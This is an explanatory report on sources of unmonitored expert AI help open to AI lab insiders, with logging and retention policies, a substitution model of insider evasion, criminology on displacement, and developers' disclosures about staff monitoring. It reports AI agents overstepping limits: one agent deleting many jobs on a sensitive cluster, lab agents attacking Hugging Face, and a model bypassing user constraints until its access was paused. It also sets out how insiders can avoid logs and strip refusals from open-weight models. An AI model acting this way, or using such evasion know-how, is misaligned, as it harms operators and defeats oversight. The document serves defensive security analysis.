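# Unmonitored sources of expert AI help available to AI lab staff

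## The three sources of AI help and who records their use

AI models can give expert help with programming, network administration, security research and many other subjects. The companies that develop the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, sell that help to the public with protections: the model declines some requests, software screens the traffic, and the company keeps logs it can review later. Some staff at these companies can also use versions of the models that are not available to outsiders. Like anyone else, staff can download a model and run it on a computer at home, or hold a private account with a rival AI company.

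The choice matters to security teams because of what lab staff can access. An insider is an employee or contractor with authorised access to a developer's systems, premises or information. A malicious insider uses that access to do harm, such as stealing a model or tampering with its training. Insider controls are an employer's measures to prevent, detect or reconstruct misuse by its staff, such as access limits, logging, device monitoring and vetting. Insiders who lacked a skill once had to ask a colleague, who might wonder why they were asking. Now a model may answer the same question, and whether anyone finds out depends a good deal on which model they used.

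### What stands between a public user and harmful help

Someone with an ordinary ChatGPT or Claude subscription who wants help breaking into a company's network first has to get past the model's own training. Developers train their public models to refuse some requests. On violence, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) rules out "instructions, tactics, or planning that could meaningfully enable violence" but allows neutral questions with a historical or educational purpose. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement on OpenAI's own test set, but about one request in twelve still got past the refusals.

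Developers surround the model with classifiers, which are separate programs that score text for particular kinds of harm. An input classifier reads the request and an output classifier reads the answer, and their results can differ. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents an output classifier with openly available weights, gives the example of a harmful request for arson techniques that gets a safe answer about how fire investigators work. A model can also answer an innocent question with more than it should. Newer designs read the request and the answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four systems, from an older pair of separate input and output classifiers to a production version that starts with a light check on the model's internal activations and has a second-stage classifier that reads the whole exchange. The production version was the most robust and the most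 efficient to run.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that when a classifier detects, for instance, a likely attempt to write malware, the company can give the model extra instructions mid-conversation to steer its answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. Repeated violations lead first to warnings and, in severe cases, to termination of the account. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI judges to be higher risk. Refusals, classifiers and account enforcement make up a model's safeguards, which limit what it will help a user do.

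Account enforcement works better when the company knows whose account it is. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks with a government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, but only for "a few use cases". OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company occasionally asks for such documents too. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* requires applicants for the company's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to supply extra identification and describe their professional use. Most people who chat with these models have presumably never shown either company an ID.

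A usage record is a stored log of prompts, outputs and account identity that someone could later review. OpenAI keeps ordinary ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them, then removes them from its systems within 30 days, with some exceptions. It may also keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Anthropic has the same 30-day limit for deleted Claude conversations, but flagged chats, which an investigator would most want to see, may be kept longer. If automated systems flag a chat as a violation of the usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

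Human review comes last, and the reviewers all work for the provider. At OpenAI, trained staff read flagged conversations in context, including the user's activity over time, and decide whether to dismiss the flag, escalate it or ban the user. A ban can extend to the person's other accounts, and if the staff see an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. For risky areas such as cyber misuse, Anthropic's software also summarizes individual interactions and then examines the summaries for patterns across an account that no single message would reveal.

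### What is missing from each source

An internal model is a model, or a version of one, that only a developer's staff and a few approved outsiders can use. A pre-release model is an internal model that staff use before any public launch, and it is often more capable than anything on sale. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. The report sketches several ways a company might share such a model, including with everyone (possibly including contractors), with selected teams, or only with a handful of leaders.

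A helpful-only model is a version that the developer has trained or configured to comply with requests without the usual refusals, for research and safety testing. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compare public use, which is subject to refusal training, content filters and metered, logged access, with staff use, which has reduced safeguards. They argue that companies accept the added risk partly because the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers. Some staff may also be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Kwon and Casper point out that an employee with such permissions could use a system for harmful purposes.

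Both papers reason largely from public statements, and Stix and colleagues call their account of internal safeguards speculative. They mention a "rogue employee" who misuses an internal system, but leave misuse outside the scope of their analysis. A developer can probably identify users inside the company more reliably than those outside it. It hired the internal users and runs the servers, so it can log every prompt they send, though a given company may not do so or may not review the logs for staff misuse.

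An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download and run on hardware they control. The download includes any refusals the developer trained into the model. Nearly all the other safeguards on a public model are services run by the company that offers it, so they are not part of the download. A model on a laptop needs no account and sends no logs to a provider, so the provider has no conversations to review and no access to revoke. The user could add a classifier such as HaloGuard 2.0, whose weights are also available. *HaloGuard 2.0* claims that running matched input and output checks lets the deployer compare them and audit disagreements, but on a private machine the deployer is the user. The user also controls the model's weights and so can remove the trained refusals.

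A personal account is an account with an AI provider that the employee, or someone close to them, holds outside the employer's administration. Nothing is missing here. The model refuses, the classifiers run, the provider stores the conversation and its staff may read it if something trips a flag. All of it belongs to another company, though, one that has no particular reason to know where the user works or to recognise a question about the employer's systems for what it is. (An employee's private account with their own employer's product is an odd case, since employer and provider are then one company, though it may well keep its customer records away from the people who investigate staff.)

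### Refusals, records and who can read them

Discussions of AI misuse tend to conflate whether a model refuses, whether a usage record exists, and whether the employer can read that record. Even in ordinary cases, knowing one of these does not always settle the others.

Some commercial customers get safeguards with hardly any record. When businesses connect their software to OpenAI's models, OpenAI keeps their prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can keep their content out of those logs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company retains neither prompts nor responses from these customers after processing a request, so its staff have no customer content to review. Safety systems still check each interaction as it happens, but some serious risks show only across many interactions. OpenAI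 hopes to narrow this gap with a new system called Private Safety Processing. Anthropic responded to the same problem by requiring a record for its most capable class of models, Mythos. Since June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, even customers with a zero-retention agreement must accept 30-day retention to use those models. A small group of approved reviewers can read the record through a controlled route, for instance after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

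A helpful-only model on a well-logged company server, by contrast, answers everything, but the employer could reconstruct the whole conversation afterwards. That record may be more useful to an investigator than a refusal, because an unlogged refusal leaves nothing to find and the person can look for help elsewhere.

ChatGPT is the clearest example of how a record can exist without the employer being able to see it, because the same product is available through work and personal accounts. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* says that administrators of employer-managed accounts may be able to access, export and audit prompts, uploaded files, outputs and sign-in activity. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes a feed of such logs that large customers can pull into their own security tools. The feed holds data for 30 days, so customers who want a longer history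 have to keep downloading it. It includes messages that an employee has locked with a PIN. A personal workspace stays under the user's control unless the organisation has verified or claimed it. The two accounts may use the same model and leave equally full records at OpenAI, but the employer can open only those from the managed account. OpenAI recommends a personal account to people who want to keep non-work activity outside their organisation's administration, which is sensible privacy advice.

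An employer can see some AI use through managed devices, which are computers and phones it configures and can monitor, and through data loss prevention (DLP) software, which scans for sensitive information leaving managed devices or networks. OpenAI describes DLP tools as monitoring data on the device, in network traffic and in storage. Neither method gives the employer the AI provider's log, and how much each covers depends on the source of AI help.

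| Source | Who runs the model | Does it refuse? | Who holds a record | Who could review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal helpful-only or pre-release model | The developer, which is also the employer | Helpful-only: no, by design. Pre-release: depends on which safeguards the developer has added so far | The developer, if it logs staff use | The employer |
| Open-weight model on local hardware | The user | As its developer trained it, while the user keeps that training in place | Only the user, if any log exists | Nobody, short of an examination of the machine |
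| Personal account with an outside provider | The provider | Yes, with classifiers as well | The provider | The provider's reviewers, and police or courts in some cases; as a rule not the employer |

The police and courts in the last row are an exception. OpenAI makes referrals to the police, and in its response to data demands from the *New York Times*, it reserves the right to keep deleted chats where the law or security requires it. A record that the employer can't see may therefore be used as evidence later.

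### Why staff use all three

Most of this use is legitimate. Researchers need helpful-only models because when a model refuses a dangerous question, they learn little about whether it could have answered. Kwon and Casper add that unrestricted versions are more useful for some research and development. Staff test pre-release models to find faults before customers do, and also use them for daily work. Stix and colleagues describe uses ranging from light personal and professional queries, to handing over part of a project, to treating the model as an independent worker.

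Researchers study open-weight models because they can inspect and alter them in ways that no outside provider would allow. These models also work offline and keep private material on the owner's machine. People use personal accounts for everyday matters, such as a tax question, a child's homework, or a medical worry they'd rather not put through a work login. Some also use them for work without their employer's approval or oversight, a practice known as shadow AI. This may break company rules, but an engineer who pastes a bug into a favourite chatbot usually just wants the bug fixed. An employee's use of one of these sources is therefore very weak evidence of bad intent.

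### Technical skill and knowledge of the company

The sources also differ in the knowledge they provide. Generic technical expertise applies in any organisation, such as how to write a script, how an operating system handles permissions or how cloud storage works. Company-specific knowledge covers where this company keeps its systems and documents, and who is responsible for them. A downloaded model or an outside provider's chatbot offers only generic expertise and public information about the company, unless the employee supplies internal material. Pasting such material into an outside account sends it outside the company, which is the kind of transfer DLP is designed to catch.

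An internal system may have both. According to Kwon and Casper, companies can let such systems read proprietary codebases, write experimental code and launch training runs, which they would never let a customer's chatbot do. Their example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which a company can configure to work on its own code and infrastructure. Stix and colleagues imagine a model that also learns about the company's security and oversight mechanisms by reviewing its code, though they found no public evidence in 2025 of what access companies actually grant.

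How much this matters depends on what the insider lacks. An engineer with three years on the storage team knows where the files are and might lack only a generic skill that an outside model could supply, while someone from another department might have the skill but not know where the files are. Marginal uplift is how much more a person can do with one source of help than with the best alternative already open to them. An internal model's knowledge of the company adds little for the storage engineer, so the model's marginal uplift over a good public or downloadable one comes mostly from greater technical ability and fewer refusals. The smaller that margin, the easier substitution becomes, where a person switches from a monitored source of help to a less monitored one that is good enough for the task.

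## How threat models treat an insider who can choose among AI sources

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, what they would need and what stands in their way. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is one of the most detailed public examples covering staff misuse of AI models. It covers internal models thoroughly but has much less on an insider who could get similar help elsewhere, a possibility that limits how much an employer's logging can help.

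### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues wrote for developers that have to report on the risks of models they use in-house, with laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice in mind. They consider both a model that causes harm on its own initiative and an employee or contractor who misuses their access. Either could sabotage the company's AI research, use a model for harm such as a large-scale cyberattack, or copy a model's weights out of the company. For each case, the developer should set out what it knows about means, motive and opportunity. This scheme comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applies it to AI agents inside four companies rather than to staff.

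An insider's means are their own skills and resources plus whatever the internal model adds. Delaney and colleagues suggest measuring what it adds through controlled experiments and by comparing its benchmark scores with those of public models. They also want to know whether the internal model refuses clearly harmful requests from authorised staff.

Insiders' motives range from personal grievance and ideology to work for a foreign government. The evidence is indirect and consists of background checks for high-risk roles, records of security violations, and figures on how many people the company has flagged.

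Opportunity is the chance to do the harm undetected. A developer would report how many people have each level of access, how many can use model versions with reduced safety filters, whether it logs every interaction with its internal models, and whether anything searches those logs for unusual patterns. Delaney and colleagues recommend sending all the insider material to regulators in a confidential annex, because a detailed account of the defences would help the person they are meant to stop. That is a strong reason, but it means outsiders will see little of the evidence.

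Delaney and colleagues expect safety arguments based on lack of means to weaken soonest, since models keep improving. A company may be unconcerned about a disgruntled employee who can't write attack code, but a better model may supply that ability. Arguments based on lack of opportunity hold up best when the company regularly has people try to defeat its controls. In the long run, Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most, though they say this mainly about AI models, which may one day have both the ability and the access to do serious harm. For human insiders, motive looks like a weaker basis for such arguments, because even world-class vetting misses some people, and the paper singles out foreign agents as hard to catch. A developer worried about its staff therefore has to rely heavily on restricting opportunity through access limits and monitoring.

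### Marginal uplift as the standard

Delaney and colleagues ask a developer to argue that using its model internally adds no meaningful marginal risk over publicly available AI systems and other tools. For insiders, evidence that the internal model gives negligible uplift over public ones strengthens the developer's case. This seems fair, because the internal model hasn't made an employee more dangerous if they could get the same help from a product that anyone can buy.

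The estimated uplift from an internal model depends on what the developer compares it with. The useful baseline is the best alternative that the insider could actually get an answer from. Comparing only benchmark scores could overlook that a helpful-only model refuses less. Comparing the model with a chatbot that refuses could exaggerate the uplift, because the insider may also have an open-weight model that doesn't refuse.

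An internal model's marginal uplift is how much it adds to the help an insider can get elsewhere, so it can fall while the danger grows. If open-weight models improve quickly and internal models improve slowly, the internal model's marginal uplift falls and the developer's safety case for it gets stronger. Meanwhile, every insider has better help than before. A developer could accurately report that its internal model adds almost nothing and still face employees who are far more capable than they were two years earlier.

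Delaney and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that insiders could cause harm without using internal models, and place that outside their scope. This limit is reasonable for a guide to reporting on internal models, but it means the framework treats public models unevenly. A developer uses them as the baseline when assessing means, but the evidence for assessing opportunity is mostly about who can use the internal model and who reads its logs. None of the listed evidence covers whether anyone would notice if the insider used a public model instead.

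### The argument from substitution

When an insider can choose among AI sources, the value of monitoring one depends on the others. A threat model can rate each source on capability and exposure. Capability is the hardest task the source can help with and won't refuse. Exposure is the chance that someone records and reviews the insider's use of the source. A careful insider picks the source with the lowest exposure among those capable enough for the task.

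Now let the employer improve its logging, so that the internal model's exposure rises from p to a higher value p′. Write q for the lowest exposure among the other sources that are good enough for the task. The insider's exposure was the smaller of p and q, and it becomes the smaller of p′ and q. So there are three cases:

- If q is below p, the insider was never going to use the internal model, and the new logging changes nothing.
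- If q lies above p, the insider's exposure rises, but never beyond q, because at that point the insider switches.
- If no other source is good enough, there is no q, and the insider faces the full increase or gives up.

The following numbers are invented for illustration, with capability on a scale from 0 to 100. An open-weight model on a home computer has a capability of 60 and an exposure of 2%. A personal account has a capability of 75, allowing for refusals, and an exposure of 15%. The internal helpful-only model has a capability of 90 and an exposure of 10% with patchy logging or 60% with thorough logging and review.

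| Task (capability needed) | Sources good enough | Choice and exposure with patchy internal logging | Choice and exposure with thorough internal logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (40) | All three | Open-weight model, 2% | Open-weight model, 2% |
| Middling (70) | Personal account, internal model | Internal model, 10% | Personal account, 15% |
| Very hard (85) | Internal model | Internal model, 10% | Internal model, 60%, or gives up |

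On the easy task, this insider never encounters the logging the employer paid for. On the middling task, the insider switches to a personal account, so a 50-point increase in the risk of exposure when using the internal model raises the insider's actual risk by only 5 points. The employer gets the full benefit of the logging only on the very hard task.

These results depend on the capability of the open-weight model. If it rises from 60 to 72, the middling task joins the easy one at 2%, both before and after the new logging. If it rises to 85, thorough logging of the internal model makes no difference to a careful insider on any of the three tasks. The most important thing to measure for this argument is therefore how close real open-weight models come to internal ones.

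Limiting access follows the same logic. Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of access to advanced internal models, based on what each person needs and potentially on security clearance. In the example, an employee without access to the helpful-only model has no source good enough for the very hard task, which is better than catching them 60% of the time. The limit does nothing about the easy task. It barely affects the middling one, because the employee uses a personal account, where the chance of catching them is 15%.

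A real plan usually has several steps, which helps the employer because the insider must bring any very hard step to the internal model, where the employer may detect it in the logs. If every step is easy, the employer has no such chance.

### Careless insiders and later investigations

All of this assumes an insider who knows roughly how capable each source is and how closely anyone watches it. Many insiders wouldn't know this. An employee might assume that nobody reads the internal logs, or use whichever AI tool is already open. Someone whose intentions form slowly may ask revealing questions before they think they have anything to hide.

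The invented example can be extended to include careless insiders. Suppose half of the insiders attempting the easy task are careful and use the open-weight model, while the other half use the internal model out of habit. With patchy logging, their average exposure is 6%, halfway between 2% and 10%. With thorough logging, it is 31%, a large gain on a task where the table shows none. But all of the gain comes from the careless half, and the careful half probably includes most of the people a developer should fear, such as an agent with professional training.

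The need for company-specific knowledge also weakens the case for substitution. If the middling task depends on how a company has set up its systems, an outside model may fall short of 70 until the insider gives it internal material, which DLP software may detect. An insider who doesn't already know the systems therefore has a reason to stay with the internal model, and the employer has a reason to log that model's use well.

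Treating exposure as one number also leaves out when the logs are reviewed. A log that nobody routinely reads may have almost no chance of stopping a theft, but investigators with a suspect will read all of it afterward. It can show what the insider learned, what else they were planning and whether anyone helped them. A provider's records of a personal account can show the same things if a court orders their release. The chance of later discovery may deter an insider who expects to stay in the country and keep a career, but it would matter less to someone who plans to leave.

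Monitoring can also change what people attempt. *Cleaning House*, a study of 392 restaurants belonging to five firms, compared theft and sales before and after each firm adopted software that watches for employee theft. Restaurants that did not yet have the software served as a comparison. Theft fell and productivity rose, mainly because existing workers changed their behaviour rather than because the firms replaced them. This is encouraging evidence about employees who know they are being watched. But the software looked for the theft itself, so the nearest equivalent at an AI company would be monitoring access to model weights or training code. Logging AI conversations is more like recording a waiter's questions about how tills work, which the waiter can ask somewhere else.

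An insider who gets AI advice on a private laptop still has to act on the company's systems to steal or sabotage anything there, and those systems can have their own logs. The insider's ability to switch to unmonitored AI limits what an employer can learn from records of AI help, but the employer may still detect the theft or sabotage itself.

### Evidence on displacement from criminology

Criminologists have for decades studied a similar worry, that offenders will just commit another crime if one is made harder. They call this displacement, and many people assume it happens. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, tested that assumption against 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing the circumstances of an offence so that it becomes harder, riskier or less rewarding. They found that displacement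 was the exception and that, when it did occur, it was usually smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

The figures appear in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, part of a guide for police. The 102 evaluations contained 572 checks for displacement, and 146 of them (26%) found it. Another 152 (27%) found that crime also fell in places or against targets that the measure did not cover, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. This may be because offenders overestimate how far a new measure reaches, or decide that crime has become too much trouble. Later reviews that pooled effect sizes instead of counting studies reached similar conclusions, mostly about crime moving to nearby areas.

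The 26% figure is a share of checks, not of offenders or offences, so it is not the chance that a blocked offender goes elsewhere. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers independently judged whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement, and readers should treat the results as a general guide.

The type of displacement also matters. A burglar who finds one street too risky can try another, but a malicious insider has access to only one employer, so the obvious thing to change is the method. Criminologists call this tactical displacement. Evaluators found it in 11 of 49 checks (22%), the lowest rate of the five types in the table. By comparison, they checked 272 times for crime moving to another place. Because there are only 11 cases of tactical displacement, and none involved a choice between AI models, they are weak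 evidence for a security policy.

The reasons displacement is often limited may be more informative than the averages. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing attributes these limits to offenders' motivation, their familiarity with other targets and methods, and how close the other opportunities are. A casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant supermarket just because the local one has improved its security, though career criminals are more likely to. People also tend to stick with methods they know, and learning a new one takes time even for the determined.

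Two of those barriers are very low for staff at an AI company. Staff know how to use other models, quite possibly as part of their job, and may have one open on another screen. Familiarity could occasionally keep an insider on the internal model, where the employer can see them, because it may be the tool they know best. Motivation varies more. An employee who idly asks how to get round a restriction resembles the shoplifter, and visible logging could well deter them. It is less likely to deter an employee who has spent months preparing to sell a model's weights.

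Online crime is a closer comparison because users can easily switch services. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines police action against "booters", websites that flood a chosen target with traffic for a few dollars a month. In December 2022 police seized 49 web domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, which took about half of the working services offline. Over half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day. In May 2023 police seized 13 more domains, and all the affected booters returned, typically within two days.

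The seizures hurt the businesses whose sites returned, which lost 80–90% of their visitors. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but the second had little apparent impact on attack numbers, and the overall effect lasted about six weeks at most. Vu and colleagues also describe earlier police action that reduced activity, which then moved to other booters. The lasting damage may have been to trust. Police had set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered, and discussions on underground forums showed that users felt less safe and that some operators had left the market.

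The booter customers' move to new services fits the substitution argument fairly well, but one difference favours employers. When police closed the booters, customers had to find another service or go without. An employer that logs its internal model keeps it available and useful, so an insider who doesn't think about the logs has no reason to switch. Many booter customers are also thought to be minors, which makes them a poor comparison for a trained insider. Still, if people with so little at stake found new services within weeks, a determined engineer should be able to do the same.

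Research on terrorism covers more committed offenders. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews evidence on crime prevention, describes an analysis that linked tighter airport security to about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, such as bombings and hostage-taking, per unit of time. Attackers may have switched from hijacking to other methods. However, four of the five studies in the analysis used data from 1968 to 1988, and much else about terrorism changed over those years. Drawing on research into situational crime prevention, Hsu and Apel (2015) argue in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* that switching methods, known as displacement, is "far from inevitable" and often depends on the specific features of the attacks.

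The research gives good grounds for thinking that logging internal models has some value even when staff can use other AI sources. Some people will give up, some will never think of switching, and some tasks will leave them no alternative. The grounds are much weaker for relying on these logs against a skilled, determined insider with an easy task. If suspicious questions to an internal model drop, an evaluator might not be able to tell whether an insider has lost interest or is now asking a model at home. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that displacement is sometimes undetectable, for instance when offenders move to crimes that few people report.

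## What developers disclose about staff access to internal models

An employer's logs can deter or catch an insider only if the employer keeps them and somebody reads them. Outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish about their logging and review. A system card, usually published around launch, describes a model and its tests. A risk report assesses the dangers of the models a company is already using, and a safety framework sets out what the company plans to do as its models become more dangerous. A reader worried about insiders would want these documents to cover which staff can use pre-release models, who can use helpful-only versions, whether the company logs those sessions, and whether anyone searches the logs for misuse by people as well as by models. Anthropic and OpenAI have described in some detail how they monitor their models, but have said much less about how they monitor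 the staff who use them.

### Six weeks with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. Delaney and colleagues, who took both dates from Anthropic's own documents, add that the company then gave the model to a small set of cybersecurity partners. It did not plan a general release because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own.

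It is less clear how many people had access to the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". That seems to rule out access for only a few leaders, but "widely" could mean two hundred people or two thousand.

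According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic's system card also mentions "helpful only" snapshots that existed alongside the standard model during training. Testers used one in a trial of how much the model helped people with virology protocols, and used others to measure its raw ability to evade safeguards and run influence operations. This does not establish how many employees could open a helpful-only snapshot.

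Some models never launch. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers an internal model, Model 2. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes it as somewhat more capable than the best model Anthropic offers to outsiders. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as having no current plans to release it externally. Internal use of such a model has no obvious end, and outsiders don't get the chance to test it that a public launch would give them.

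People a company has not authorised may also be able to use its internal models. In April 2026 contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic obtained an access key they should not have had, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the same report. The key gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was available for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off access within 90 minutes of finding out.

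### Anthropic's plans and its present monitoring

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. The third major version, from February 2026, introduced regular risk reports and a public list of goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI-development work and have AI search them for security threats and for "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". The planned searches would deal directly with misuse by staff.

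Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a target date of 1 January 2027 for "moving toward" what the company calls an "eyes on everything" state. The phrase "moving toward" leaves some room for partial progress. The goal was still open when Anthropic updated the page on 19 October 2026. Anthropic says its roadmap goals are public goals on which it will grade itself, rather than hard commitments. The planned records cover critical development activities, so they might not include an employee's conversation with a model about something else.

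Anthropic asks for more in its recommendations to the whole industry. Once AI can replace a developer's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, the developer should be able to make a strong case that even malicious employees with the highest access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledges that this means accounting for internal tools that are less restricted than its products. It expects a developer to need an internal usage policy, plus compartments, controls or monitoring that apply to everyone, including the chief executive.

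The company does not commit to meeting this standard alone. Its reason is that if careful developers slow down while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That argument is stronger for a pause in development than for insider controls. A developer that stops its staff from misusing its own model has removed that particular danger whatever its rivals do, although it may pay for this in slower research. (Its main security standard has in any case excluded sophisticated insiders since May 2025, according to Anthropic's record of policy changes.)

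Current practice is more limited. In a February 2026 sabotage risk report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model, Anthropic lists automated checks on the use of its programming tool, checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring, and what staff happen to notice in their daily work. But the report covers harm that a model causes on its own initiative and excludes deliberate harm by people. In another risk assessment from earlier in 2026, Anthropic said it hoped to "improve the coverage of internal monitoring", which implies that coverage was incomplete.

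According to ai.rud.is's account of the August report, two automated monitors scan records of internal use after the fact. They cover all of some kinds of traffic but far less than 1% of others, and part of the monitoring covers only the model's output, not the prompt that produced it. A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 sessions a week to researchers in AI control, the study of how to keep a model from doing damage even if it tries to. Judging by their field, these reviewers are looking for misbehaving models. Anthropic's security team may well look for staff misconduct, since the report lists central monitoring for anomalies among ten controls that protect model weights. However, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten, and the public can't tell which.

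The August report describes an incident involving an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how people found out. Anthropic believes that this agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but can't confirm this without a log. Nobody has suggested that the employee meant harm, but an investigator who did suspect an employee would have had no log to check either. New controls would probably prevent a repeat, though the automated monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

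The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a second gap, in which a setting meant only for internal use switched off the bioweapon classifiers for roughly 50,000 outside contractors for eleven months. Vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted the contractors, who give feedback on the models' answers. The setting also switched off logging, though according to ai.rud.is this affected only the logging of classifier flags. Anthropic still had transcripts and found no evidence of concerning misuse when it later searched them, but during those eleven months nothing directed reviewers to the parts that mattered. The episode also implies that some internal users work without these classifiers by design, though it doesn't show how many.

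Anthropic's rules on what a risk report must cover add little to what is disclosed about staff access. A report must cover an internal model once the company decides that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those of earlier models. Both tests concern the model itself, so a helpful-only version of an older model, whose main danger is what an employee might do with it, would not obviously meet either.

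Staff may also get a new model before Anthropic has finished checking how it behaves. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes a retired goal under which a designated executive could, and usually would, allow temporary internal use before the alignment audit was complete. Risk reports were to examine such decisions afterwards.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI gave staff limited, monitored access, then paused it after seeing unwanted behaviour. It restored limited access after adding a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. This is good evidence that OpenAI monitors at least one pre-release model and can withdraw staff access to it. OpenAI tested the new monitor by replaying some earlier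 internal sessions, so it must have kept some records of them.

The monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing its user's constraints or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. This protects an honest employee if the model misbehaves, but it does little to stop a dishonest employee, because that employee would receive the alert. OpenAI may have other systems to catch dishonest employees, but it mentions none in this post. It also doesn't state how many staff have access or what their roles are.

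OpenAI recognises the problem in principle. Delaney and colleagues quote its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as requiring safeguards robust to malicious actors "either internal or external". Developers also run models internally with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. This became plain in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face. In a post on its own similar incidents, Anthropic mentions requirements that outside partners must meet before they run pre-release models without cyber safeguards.

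Delaney and colleagues cite illustrative measures from Google DeepMind's safety framework for high-stakes internal uses in which the model might undermine human control. These measures, too, address risks from the model rather than misuse by staff. Elon Musk has reportedly said that xAI has no safety department because everyone is responsible for safety, but thezvi, who repeats the claim, is not sure it is true. If it is, it is unclear who would check staff logs for misuse, although a security team could do so.

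Anthropic and OpenAI can be compared on all four points.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, in its July 2026 post |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who can use pre-release models | Wide internal use of Mythos Preview; no figure in the policy or roadmap | "Limited" use; silent on roles and numbers |
| Staff who can use helpful-only versions | Such versions exist, with some research uses named; policy and roadmap silent on who has them | Silent |
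| Logging of staff sessions | Partial, with at least one employee's use unlogged | Monitoring, and some stored records; silent on how much OpenAI keeps and for how long |
| Review for misuse by people | A goal for 1 January 2027 | Silent |

### The case for logging all internal use

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for full logging of internal AI use in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, published in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* in April 2025. He wrote that developers use unreleased models for important work, such as writing security-critical code and analysing the results of safety tests. Adler thinks this is more like handling pathogens in a laboratory than driving a faulty prototype car around its maker's campus, which endangers no one outside, because a model that helps write the code meant to contain it might find a way out.

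At a minimum, he wants companies to log every internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the logs for signs of scheming, and follow up on anything worrying. He expects this to become too slow as models improve, and would then have companies run all internal use inside systems that can intervene during the session.

Adler concluded from public materials that internal use was probably largely unmonitored. He advised readers to assume that a company lacks visibility into internal use unless it specifically says otherwise. This reasonably puts the burden of proof on companies, but it is a weak guide to what they actually do, since a company might log everything without disclosing it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported some monitoring, but the Anthropic employee whose use was not logged and the company's very low sampling rates for some traffic suggest that Adler was at least partly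 right.

Adler was worried about misbehaving AI, so his argument needs some adjustment to apply to people. The same log would serve both purposes, but a reviewer has to look for different things in it. If an employee asks a helpful-only model for something harmful and it complies, the model has done what its user wanted, and a monitor built to detect disobedience may not flag the exchange. To catch the employee, a reviewer has to read the prompts, know who wrote them, and have some idea of what that person's job involves, because a biosecurity researcher and a payroll manager could ask the same question for very different reasons.

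A company might not log everything for several plausible reasons, including cost. Storing text is cheap, but Anthropic's monitors are large AI models that read other models' output, and every alarm that passes the filters takes up a specialist's time. Logging everything and reviewing only a sample would cost far less than monitoring it all. Investigators would still have a full record, though most misuse would go unnoticed at the time.

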